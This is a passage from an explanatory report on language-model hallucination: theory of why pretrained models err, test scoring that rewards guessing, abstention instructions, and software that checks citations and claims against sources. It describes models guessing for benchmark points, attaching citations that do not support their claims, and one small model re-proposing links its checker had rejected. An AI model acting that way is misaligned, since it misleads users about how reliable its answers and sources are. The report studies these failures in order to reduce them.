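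The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. False documents would add more errors, so the bound is conservative. It is useful only if the model is roughly calibrated. Pretrained models usually are, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so after it. Falsehoods must also greatly outnumber valid statements. For a question with many acceptable answers, |*V*|/|*E*| can be so large that the bound falls to zero.

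The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated in the theorem's sense.

*Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, treated a statement as fact if it could appear in the kind of documents that supplied the training text, regardless of whether it was true. A model trained only on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even something true. The 2026 version avoids this by dividing statements into valid ones and errors from the start.

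A second theorem by Kalai and colleagues covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. After pretraining, a model's hallucination rate on these facts should be at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. National capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. A correction for limited data lowers this minimum by about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and 1.5 points with 100 million, so the theorem is informative only for very large training sets.

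This account explains invented references less well. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most papers appear in many places and few should be one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This is a conjecture, and both explanations fit the fall in accuracy from famous papers to little-cited ones.

### Why tests reward guessing

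After pretraining, companies train models further to make answers more helpful and accurate, which removes many falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how developers grade them. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores 0.05 points on average, while declining scores none, so declining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

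The researchers found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers on a ten-point scale. An answer that does not help the user may score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors may score 5 or 6.

In their own run of SimpleQA, o4-mini again ranked above GPT-5-mini when only correct answers were counted, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

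The arithmetic is certain, but the claim that such rankings shape models rests on reasoning about incentives. The researchers did not test it by training two models under different grading rules and comparing them. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini despite its lower score on this test, so a company can put reliability above a ranking. Web search does not remove the incentive, according to OpenAI's preprint, because a guess still scores better than declining whenever a search finds nothing conclusive.

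### One hundred questions

An instruction to decline when unsure works against this habit of guessing. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 70 correctly and 30 incorrectly. A mild instruction might prevent 18 of the wrong answers and 7 of the right ones, while a strict instruction might prevent 27 of the wrong answers and 35 of the right ones.

| Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, out of answers given |
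|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| Mild | 63 | 12 | 25 | 16% |
| Strict | 35 | 3 | 62 | 8% |

The error rate falls because the model tends to be more uncertain when its answers are wrong. If it declined 25 questions at random, it would avoid seven or eight wrong answers on average, and the error rate among the rest would stay at 30%. But uncertainty is an imperfect signal, and stricter instructions lose more right answers for each error they prevent. The mild instruction loses fewer than one right answer for every two errors it prevents. Going from mild to strict prevents nine more errors but loses 28 more right answers, about three for each error.

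In the last three errors, the model is highly confident in its answer. A study of small open models by Simhi and colleagues helps to explain such cases. It sorts hallucinations by whether the model has stored the right answer and how certain it is of the wrong one. An instruction to decline "if unsure" can only affect the cases where the model is uncertain. Simhi and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity to push them towards correct answers. This reduced hallucinations by up to 22% where the model had stored the right answer, and by less than 8% where it had not.

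When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini never to decline a question, the share it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about six of the roughly 62 extra answers per 100 questions were right. The model had therefore been withholding mostly wrong answers, and the instruction made it give them without improving what it could recall.

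Whether a mild or a strict instruction is better depends on the cost of an error. Under the scoring rule described earlier, a penalty of *k* points makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). Setting this equal to a chosen threshold *t* and solving for *k* gives a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is one point for a threshold of 50%, three points for 75% and nine points for 90%. (OpenAI's preprint gives two points for 75%, which is a misprint.)

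In the invented case, with a one-point penalty, the mild instruction scores 51 points and the strict one scores 32. With a three-point penalty, they score 27 and 26. With a nine-point penalty, the mild instruction scores −45 and the strict one scores 8.

### Whether models apply a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the prompt so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes. They tested this with four leading models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and compared it with a simple check, in which software had the model answer each question twice, then asked the same model whether the two answers agreed. If they did not, the software recorded the question as declined.

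The table shows the average score per question when a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one. The prompt instead offered partial credit for declining, which creates the same incentive.

| Model | Neither | Rule in the prompt | Two answers compared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
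| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped all four models, and they declined more often as the threshold rose, but still not nearly often enough. With a penalty of three or nine points, every model scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have earned a higher score.

Smaller models do worse still. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models on short factual questions, with the threshold written into the prompt. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

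Moon found almost the same result in four other models, where the higher threshold raised the share of questions declined by at most 3.4 percentage points. These models declined only 38% to 66% of questions, so they had more room to decline than models that already declined nine in ten. A prompt can therefore make a model look cautious without making its refusals depend on how likely it is to be right. One version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions, although it got 32% of those right when told to answer, so about 155 right answers were lost. Two paraphrases of the same rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

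Moon then tested the models without requiring them to judge their own confidence. The prompt showed a model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold, so the model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. A gradual response to the threshold would also score well below 1, but 0.037 is close to no response. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but the threshold still made little difference when they had to judge their own answers.

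All these models are small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Moon used short questions that the models answered from memory. Results from some larger models are more encouraging. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test with four options. They measured how confident GPT-4o and three large open models were in their answers, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. The models tended to abstain on the questions where their confidence had been low.

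To test whether confidence caused the choice to answer or abstain, the researchers compared the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. They then added the difference to the model's activity on other questions. Pushing the activity towards high confidence made the model abstain less, and pushing it towards low confidence made it abstain more. So in at least this model, "decline if unsure" refers to a confidence signal that the network computes and uses to decide whether to answer.

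The models also abstained more when Kumaran and colleagues told them to use a higher threshold, but the models did not apply the thresholds accurately. Moon's summary of these results notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. Each question had four options, so even a random guess is right 25% of the time, and a model that applied the threshold correctly should have answered almost every question.

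### Familiar names

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studying the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found a mechanism that could explain some confident errors. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features is active by default and pushes the model towards replying that it can't answer. Other features respond to names that appeared often in the training data, and these suppress the default group.

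When a user asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the familiar name suppresses the model's default of declining, and the model answers. For the made-up name Michael Batkin, the default stays active and the model declines. When the researchers switched on the features for known answers while asking about Batkin, the model replied that he played chess.

The mechanism can go wrong when a name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. This could also explain why the models in Fan and colleagues' side experiment gave wrong answers more often about real but obscure papers than about invented ones. The intervention shows that these features affected Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers, but not how many ordinary hallucinations they cause or whether larger models work the same way.

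An instruction to decline when unsure might strengthen the model's default of declining, but a familiar name might still override it. No experiment has compared the strength of these two influences. If this idea is right, instructions should work better for questions about unknown people and papers than for questions about unfamiliar details of well-known ones.

### Memory and retrieved pages

Search adds a page to the model's context but doesn't remove what the model learned in training, and the two can conflict. Walters and colleagues traced one such conflict through qwen3-8b, where a footballer's old club, learned in training, overtook the new club given on the page in the network's final layers. An instruction to use only the supplied page gives the page more weight, but it doesn't separate the page from what the model learned in training, because the model produces every word from a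 single calculation that uses both.

The conflict is worst when the page omits the needed fact. A page that contradicts the model's memory at least puts the correct words into the context. If the museum's staff page names the director but not the year she took office, the context contains nothing to correct a plausible year from memory. The instruction then has to make the model notice that the year is missing.

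A page that supplies only part of an answer might increase confident errors. Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, gave Claude Sonnet 160 questions that each required three linked facts, and added up to three of the facts to the prompt. The study measured how well a confident tone predicted that a more thorough retrieval system would have answered better. A value of 0.5 means no relation, and higher values mean the model sounded more confident on the questions where it did worse. The value rose from 0.613 with no facts to 0.656 with one, then fell to 0.536 with all three.

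The rise is small enough to be due to chance. A request to express genuine uncertainty about the missing facts may also have had very little effect. Lathkar reports that it lowered the value from 0.656 to 0.538, but the higher figure comes from Claude and the lower one from GPT-4o, whose value without the request appears to have been 0.564.

### Citations that come after the answer

A model may settle on a statement before finding a source for it, so a citation does not necessarily show where the statement came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) separates two properties of citations in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers with the help of retrieved documents. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote.

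Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One retrieved document states this, and another describes Berlin's nightlife. A model that already has the answer in memory may cite the first document because it agrees, or the second just because it contains the word "Berlin". The researchers call this post-rationalization, and they found it in up to 57% of citations in their experiment with altered documents.

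Unfaithful citations are unavoidable in systems that write the whole answer first and then run a separate search for documents to attach to it, because those documents can't have influenced the wording. Other systems write the answer and its citations together, which makes faithful citations possible but doesn't guarantee them.

A citation added after a model has written a statement from memory can still be useful, because a reader can confirm the statement if the document supports it. But the citation can mislead when the memory is wrong. Suppose a model names the former director of the Ellery Maritime Museum as the current one, then looks for a page to cite. It may find the programme of a conference where she spoke three years ago, which contains both her name and the museum's. The out-of-date answer then links to a real page that looks relevant.

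Telling a model to "cite a source for every claim" does little to prevent this, because the model can add a link to each sentence even when the linked page doesn't support it. Fan and colleagues put such an instruction in every HalluHard question, and the best model with search still failed on about 30% of its cited claims.

Wallat and colleagues give an example of an answer with citations in the wrong places. The question is how long the character Gabby was in a coma in the novel *The Choice*, and the answer is three months. The response has five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice", which the user already had or did not need, and none on "three months".

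Training could encourage this habit. A person or program grading answers can see at once whether a citation is present, but needs several minutes to read the source. If graders reward answers for having citations, models will learn to include them. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tests it.

### Asking for honesty and ordering a check

There are good reasons to think the limits of instructions are not permanent. Newer models follow instructions better. GPT-4o obeyed Hintsanen's instruction to abstain in cases where GPT-3.5-turbo did not. In three of the model families that Moon tested, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. Fan and colleagues argue that keeping to supplied documents is closely tied to the ability to follow instructions. If they are right, better instruction-following should remove many unsupported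 claims without any change in what models store.

Internal evidence supports the same conclusion. Kumaran and colleagues found that models have a usable confidence signal and already act on it, so a better-trained model could apply a stated threshold much more accurately. Kalai and colleagues' theorems don't rule this out, because they apply to pretraining, and a finished model can still decline to answer. A model that followed instructions perfectly might make very few unsupported claims if it had good search results in its context.

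A model that perfectly obeyed an instruction to be accurate would still make errors when it was confident in a wrong answer. It would also still copy false statements from web pages, and the questions it now declines would remain unanswered. Reducing these failures requires new information, which a prompt can direct the model to get. For example, "Open the museum's staff page and copy the sentence that names the director" adds a step that could change the answer, whereas "Be accurate about the director's name" only calls for honesty.

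In a test described in OpenAI's preprint, researchers asked models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told them to give the number if they knew it. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spelling the word out. Spelling helps because a single token often contains several letters, and writing them out puts each letter into the context separately.

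Comparing two answers, as Kalai and colleagues did, also provides information that a single answer lacks. For Gemini 3 Pro, the comparison cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of questions, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. It would have caught the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, since no two of them agreed. When answers disagree, though, this method can only decline to answer and can't correct the error.

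An outside source can correct a wrong answer as well as stop the model from giving it, as the Wikipedia pages that Walters and colleagues pasted into gemma-4-31b's prompt did. In the invented case of 100 questions, suppose that looking up each answer corrects 20 of the 30 errors and makes one of the 70 right answers wrong. The model then gives 89 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and declines no questions. Its error rate of 11% is lower than under the mild instruction, and it gives more than twice as many right answers as under the strict one.

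A model told to check its answer may skip the step or do it badly. It may search, read only the snippets and report that it has verified the answer. It may also open the right page and keep the old answer, as qwen3-8b sometimes did. But an instruction to check is easier to enforce than a request for honesty, because the software records searches and page visits. A developer can see whether the model opened the staff page and reject the answer if it did not.

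## Checking that a source exists

Software can test whether a reference exists without relying on the model's judgement. urlhealth, a program that Rao and colleagues released with their study of invented links, does this for web addresses in 83 lines of code and contains no language model. PyPI's *urlhealth*, its page in the public index of Python packages, gives the steps:

1. The program requests the page.
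2. If the server returns the page normally, the program labels the link live.
3. If the server replies "not found", the program looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine. If there is one, it labels the link dead and supplies the address of the copy. If there is none, it labels the link as likely hallucinated.
4. After any other reply, or no reply, it labels the link unknown.

When a link is dead and the archive has no copy, the model may have invented the link, or the page may have existed without being archived. This uncertainty matters less when checking a source than when measuring how often models invent links, because the reader can't open the page either way and the model should replace the link.

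### The trial on 435 questions

Rao and colleagues gave the tool to three models and asked them 435 questions from ExpertQA. The models could check their links, replace any that failed and check again. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this while they searched. Google's interface did not allow a developer's own tool to run alongside its search, so Gemini 2.5 Pro checked its links after writing its answer.

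| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links that did not load, without the tool | 16.0% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Links that did not load, final answers with the tool | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Likely invented, all links proposed with the tool | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Dead but archived, all links proposed with the tool | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Unknown, all links proposed with the tool | 19.7% | 10.3% | 20.2% |

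The paper reports that GPT-5.1 invented 1.8% of its links but that only 0.6% failed to load. These figures seem contradictory because an invented link shouldn't load. The most likely explanation is that they cover different sets of links. The 0.6% is a share of the links in final answers, while the 1.8% is a share of all the links the model proposed, presumably including those it dropped after checking them. Gemini's figures fit this explanation, but Claude's don't. Dead or invented links made up 0.5% of the links Claude proposed and 0.8% of those in its final answers, so it would have had to drop working links more readily than broken ones. The paper does not reconcile the figures.

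The starting rates are also puzzling. GPT-5.1's rate of 16.0% is nearly twice its rate on the full set of questions, even though urlhealth counts fewer kinds of failure. The links on the full set came from the search tools' lists of sources, about 46 per question for GPT-5.1. With urlhealth, the model gave only 11 per question. If the starting rates come from the same lists, the trial compares everything the search returned with a much smaller selection, and some share of the improvement might have happened without checking. Running the same prompts with urlhealth switched off would measure that share.

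### Links that remain unknown

The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because sites block automated visitors or limit their requests. Rao and colleagues opened 600 such links, from answers written without the tool, in a real browser. Of these, 32% loaded normally, 57% led to a paywall or another barrier on a working site, and 11% were dead.

If the links from the trial were similar, the unknown ones would raise the share of dead links by about two percentage points for GPT-5.1 and by one to two points for the other models. The true share after checking would then be roughly 1.5% to 3%, which is still low.

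An access barrier also proves only that the site works. A publisher that blocks all automated visitors will block a request for an invented article too. For academic papers, a database of publications can often show whether a paper exists when the publisher's site can't.

### When the model ignores the result

The tool was much less effective with GPT-5 nano, a smaller model that the researchers tried first. The model called urlhealth but then proposed the rejected links again. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 invented links remained, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not load.

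In this design, the safeguard still depends partly on how the model uses the result. A developer can remove that dependence by running urlhealth on the finished answer and having software delete every link labelled as likely hallucinated. The software could replace links to dead pages with links to the archived copies. Deleting a link leaves a sentence without a source, so the developer also has to decide whether to remove the sentence, mark it as unsourced or send it back to the model.

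### References that lead to another paper

A bibliography entry needs a second check, because a working link can lead to a different paper. Ansari's *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classified 100 fabricated references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. In four of them, the main fault was a valid identifier that belonged to an unrelated paper. One reference named five authors and a paper on few-shot learning, but its identifier led to a paper with a different title and authors. Rao and colleagues write that checking links would catch every type of fabrication in Ansari's study, but urlhealth would label these four links live.

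*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a guide for lecturers who mark computing dissertations, recommends first looking for the publication in a database such as Crossref or PubMed, trying variations of the title if necessary. If the publication exists, the lecturer then compares the citation's authors, year, journal and page numbers with the database's record.

Automated versions of this check raise many false alarms when invented references are rare. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined 9,281 references in 50 survey papers on AI. Software matched 8,645 of them to existing records. Further checks of the other 636 found only 13 that were invented or mixed details from different works. Many of the rest were real items, such as blog posts and theses, that the software had failed to match. The software labeled eight of the 13 as partial matches because they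 resembled real works, so a checker that reported only missing records would not have flagged them.

A reference with no record is more likely to be invented if a model wrote the reference list, because models invent a larger share of their references than people do. Even then, the missing record does not prove that the reference was invented, but it is a reason to look further.

### Fetching the record

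A program can also supply the correct bibliographic details. Rao and Callison-Burch built clibib, which fetches a paper's bibliography entry so the model does not have to compose it. It queries a server that runs software from the reference manager Zotero and draws on records that publishers have deposited in databases. The server returns exactly one record for a DOI. If the request contains only a title, clibib chooses the candidate whose title shares the most words with it, which is less reliable.

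The researchers tested clibib in two ways on the same 931 papers for which they had measured errors in bibliography entries. In the one-stage version, the model searched the web for the paper's DOI or address, called clibib and wrote a new entry, in one process. The two-stage version started from the model's original entry. Software fetched the database record and discarded it if its title was too different from the paper's. The model then received both entries, without access to search, and followed a rule to copy the database's details if the titles matched and otherwise leave the original unchanged.

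With the two-stage version, the share of entries that were correct in every field rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The table shows the results for individual fields. A damaged field is one that was correct before the model used clibib and wrong or missing afterwards.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fields, without clibib | 81.4% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| Correct fields, one stage | 86.7% | 84.0% | not tested |
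| Correct fields, two stages | 92.5% | 87.2% | 94.9% |
| Damaged fields, one stage | 4.3% | 5.3% | not tested |
| Damaged fields, two stages | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Overall, the one-stage version damaged 4.8% of the correct fields and the two-stage version 0.8%. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the difference to the simpler task in the second stage, where the model compares two finished entries and mostly has to copy. In the one-stage version, the model has to search, pick the right paper, interpret the tool's output and write an entry, and a mistake at any of these steps can spoil a detail that was correct.

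That explanation is plausible, but the two versions differed in other ways. The two-stage software received the paper's own address or DOI from the researchers' dataset, whereas the one-stage model had to find it, as would a user who knows only a title and an author. The one-stage model also wrote each entry afresh, and a model that answers the same question twice will often change a few details even without a new tool. Some of the 4.8% is probably this variation. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same identifier and measure how many fields change when the model repeats the task without clibib.

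If the titles match, software could copy the details from the database without a second call to the model. This would remove the remaining risk of copying errors, but the software would need its own way to recognise the same title when it is formatted differently.

Copying a paper's details from a record works only if the lookup finds one. In the one-stage test, 11.1% of lookups found nothing. The rate was 14.7% for recent papers and 18.2% for papers on artificial intelligence, many of which appear as preprints or at workshops and lack a DOI. Entries in which the model had given another paper's details were also hard to repair. In the two-stage test, two of these 14 entries became fully correct, compared with 57.9% of entries with only one or two errors.

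The measured gains may be somewhat too large, because the researchers used the same Zotero server to build much of their answer key, so an error in its records would count as correct. They repeated the analysis on the three subjects for which they had also consulted an independent database, and the gains were larger there, which is reassuring. But this is only a partial check, because the independent database had matched just 22 of the 250 papers originally selected in quantum computing, one of those three subjects.

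### Letting the model cite only what it retrieved

urlhealth and clibib repair references after the model has written them. A stricter design prevents the model from writing web addresses in its citations at all. The model cites each retrieved page by a short identifier, and software turns the identifier into a link.

Suppose a search about the Ellery Maritime Museum returns five pages, which the software numbers 1 to 5. If the model cites page 3, the staff page, for the director's name, the reader sees a link to that page. If the model cites page 9, the software finds no such page and can drop the citation or reject the answer. The model can't cite an annual report that the museum never published, because no number refers to it.

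The software has to ensure that every citation refers to a retrieved source. OpenAI gives developers sample code that extracts source identifiers from an answer, but the code checks only that each one has the right form. A made-up identifier in that form would pass, so the developer must also compare each identifier with the list of retrieved sources. The documentation for *OpenAIBackend*, part of the open-source library Citeformer, describes a stricter method. The library requests the answer in a fixed format in which every citation must be a whole number from 1 to the number of sources, so an answer in that format cannot cite an invented source.

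Several companies build similar controls into their products. Anthropic can split the documents a developer supplies into sentences and have Claude cite them by position. Software then copies the quoted passage from the document, so Claude does not have to reproduce it. Anthropic says these citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes a comparable system that records which words in an answer are based on which supplied documents.

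Anthropic's live web search always attaches citations, each with a page's address and a passage from that page. OpenAI's and Google's search tools also supply citations automatically, so developers who use any of these tools don't need to ask the model to write addresses.

A request returns an error if it combines Anthropic's citation feature for supplied documents with its option for forcing an answer into a strict data format. Anthropic also warns that a prompt asking only for JSON, a common data format, may produce few or no citations. A model may still include a web address in its answer outside the citation system, so a developer who wants a firm rule must also check the text for addresses.

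Retrieved pages can also be dead, as many were in Claude Sonnet 4.5's search results on ExpertQA. Citing sources by identifier prevents invented addresses, and a tool such as urlhealth finds pages that have disappeared, so a careful developer would use both.

### Working links that do not support the claim

The checks in this section would not catch the error in the museum's supposed founding date of 1974, which is cited to a staff page that gives no date. urlhealth labels the link live, the page's title is correct, and the identifier belongs to a page the model retrieved.

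On HalluHard's research questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking with search produced about seven times as many such cases as wrong references, so even a perfect check on references would have missed most of its errors.

Replacing a dead link could make a citation worse. The dead link may have pointed to the page that contained the fact, and the model may replace it with a working page on the same subject that does not mention that fact. Rao and colleagues measured whether the links in the final answers loaded, but not whether the replacement pages supported the sentences that cited them.

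## Checking that the source supports the claim

A verifier is a program or second model that checks an answer's references or claims against sources. It splits the answer into claims, finds the passage cited for each one and decides whether the passage supports it. Then it keeps, corrects, deletes or flags the claim. To catch the museum's unsupported founding date, a verifier has to read the staff page and find that it gives no date.

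The typical problem for a verifier is a claim that goes slightly further than its source. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved biomedical questions. A judge model then compared 4,649 of their citations to real papers with the claims beside them. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7% and did not support it in 15.9%.

### Splitting an answer into claims

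Software can match claims with links without using a model. Onweller and colleagues built a parser that uses the formatting marks in a report to find every link. A second program then downloads each linked page. The parser cannot match a sentence that has no link.

Splitting a sentence into separate facts gives each fact its own check, but it can make the results less accurate. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for answers that cite pages of long documents. The verifier was 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points less accurate when it split claims into separate facts and required every fact to pass. Under that rule, a verifier that wrongly rejects 3% of correct facts will reject about 14% of correct claims that contain five facts (1 − 0.97⁵).

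### Quoting before writing

In quote-first answering, the model copies a passage from a source, software confirms that the passage is on the page, and the model then writes the claim from the passage. This check is an ordinary text search, so it takes almost no compute and doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Developers who use Anthropic's citation feature don't pay for the quoted words as output, because software copies them. The feature doesn't guarantee a citation for every item, though, and Anthropic tells developers who extract data with it to check for missing citations.

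A genuine quotation may not fully support the claim it is attached to. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 synthetic clinical questions and relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The prompt required an exact quotation for every claim. Software checked the quotations, and a judge model decided whether they fully supported the claim. The judge then searched the same guideline sections for evidence that the quotations had left out.

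| Share of all claims | With a genuine quotation | Fully supported by the quotation | Fully supported after the second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation didn't mention when to start.

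Claude Opus 5 made 401 claims whose quotations were genuine but did not fully support them. The second search found the missing evidence for 316. Another 54 overstated the strength or scope of a recommendation, or presented an association as a cause. The remaining 31 added a detail that the judge could not find in the text the model had received. Most of the claims were therefore sound, but their quotations were too short. Deleting all 401 would have removed 316 sound claims along with the 85 bad ones.

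These models wrote each sentence first and then attached the quotation. Strict quote-first answering reverses that order, which should leave less room for extra details, but the study did not compare the two orders. A prompt that told the models to quote support for every point helped most of them but did not fully solve the problem.

Quotations can also mislead when they are taken out of context. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in 4% to 6% of the passages that two deep research agents extracted from single documents.

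### Judging whether the passage implies the claim

An entailment check tests whether the claim must be true if the passage is true. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training deep research agents, gives its checking model an example in which a source reports only a company's launch in 2024, and so does not fully support the claim that the company "launched in 2024 and raised $10 million".

A page can be on the right topic without supporting the claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that retrieval systems find pages by similarity, which works in both directions, while logical support works in only one. A page about the museum director's career is similar to the claim that she took office in 2023, but supports it only if it gives the year.

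MiniCheck, released in 2024, is a specialised model for checking whether a source supports a claim. In Qian and colleagues' test of 928 claims, it classified 82.9% correctly but accepted only 57.5% of the supported ones. The test put it at a disadvantage, because many of the pages were scans and MiniCheck received only the text that software had extracted from them.

Large general models that judged claims in a single step, with the page image available, scored 82% to 88%. Some accepted too many unsupported claims (15% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 23% for Claude Opus 4.8). AtomCite used the same models but checked the text and the image of each page separately. It accepted 5% to 6% of unsupported claims and classified about 93% of all claims correctly.

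*ScientistCrew* (2026), a set of agents for writing scientific papers, did even better on errors its developers had planted. Across three runs, its auditors caught every citation that pointed to the wrong paper and every claim the developers had widened beyond its evidence, with two false alarms. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Of 1,909 errors that models had made on their own, AtomCite missed 1% to 3%, and in every case it missed, the cited page partly supported the claim.

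Entailment checks are weakest on conclusions that draw on several sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) gives the example of a report that recommended one design for image generators over another, based on Stable Diffusion. One of the report's sources describes a model that beat a version of Stable Diffusion in human ratings, but a table in the same source shows that the model scored lower on an automatic test. A verifier that stops at the first supporting passage would accept the recommendation.

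Singha Roy and colleagues use one agent to collect evidence for a conclusion and another to look for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then scores the claim from 1 (faithful) to 5. They count a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. Depending on the question set, 25% to 27% of claims from GPT-5.6 Sol scored that high, as did 45% to 54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% from Gemini Deep Research.

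These figures depend heavily on how many caveats the judge expects, and an agent told to find objections will usually find some. Scores of 4 or 5, which indicate severe overstatement, are probably more informative. The judge gave these scores to 1% to 3% of Sol's claims and 22% to 35% of Gemini's.

### Looking for fresh evidence

A verifier can also run its own searches, which lets it check claims that have no citation. RARR, a 2023 system, retrieves evidence and rewrites statements that the evidence does not support. SAFE, the snippet-based checker from 2024, runs five Google searches per claim. According to Fan and colleagues, it works well for easy facts that appear in encyclopedias.

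SAFE works badly for deep research reports. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 621 claims from such reports, and it classified 55.9% correctly. Accepting every claim would have scored higher, since about 60% were supported. SAFE rejected 59% of the supported claims, probably because the evidence for a technical claim rarely fits in a snippet. The paper's own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, summarises whole documents and then generates follow-up questions about the details. It scored 83.4% with the same underlying model, GPT-4.1.

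The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval because experts had revised the answer key over three rounds after reading arguments from AI verifiers, and in two of those rounds the verifier was a version of DeepFact-Eval. It is reassuring that DeepFact-Eval also agreed with 84.6% and 82.0% of the original labels on two older test sets.

DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 but also lowers accuracy to 76.3%. AtomCite, which reads only the cited page and a few neighbouring ones, costs about $0.024 per claim. For a report with 100 claims, that comes to $116, $21 or about $2.40. A developer could run AtomCite first and use DeepFact-Eval only for claims that fail or have no citation.

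### Deleting, repairing or flagging

Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. A verifier flags 85 of the unsupported claims, but also 90 of the 900 supported ones. Deleting every flagged claim leaves 825 claims, 15 of them unsupported. The error rate falls from 10% to 1.8%, but about half of the deleted claims were supported.

The same verifier gives different results when the original answers are better or worse:

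| Unsupported claims out of 1,000 | Errors deleted | Errors left | Error rate afterwards | Good claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 255 | 45 | 6.7% | 70 |
| 100 | 85 | 15 | 1.8% | 90 |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 0.3% | 98 |

Deleting the claims a verifier flags becomes harder to justify as models improve. In the bottom row, deletion removes nearly six good claims for every error it removes. A developer would then need a verifier with fewer false alarms, or a less drastic response than deletion.

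One such response is to search again before deleting a flagged claim. In the case with 100 errors, suppose a second search finds support for 70 of the 90 good claims that the verifier flagged, but also wrongly clears 5 of the 85 errors it flagged. The answer then keeps 900 claims, of which 20 (2.2%) are wrong, and loses only 20 good claims.

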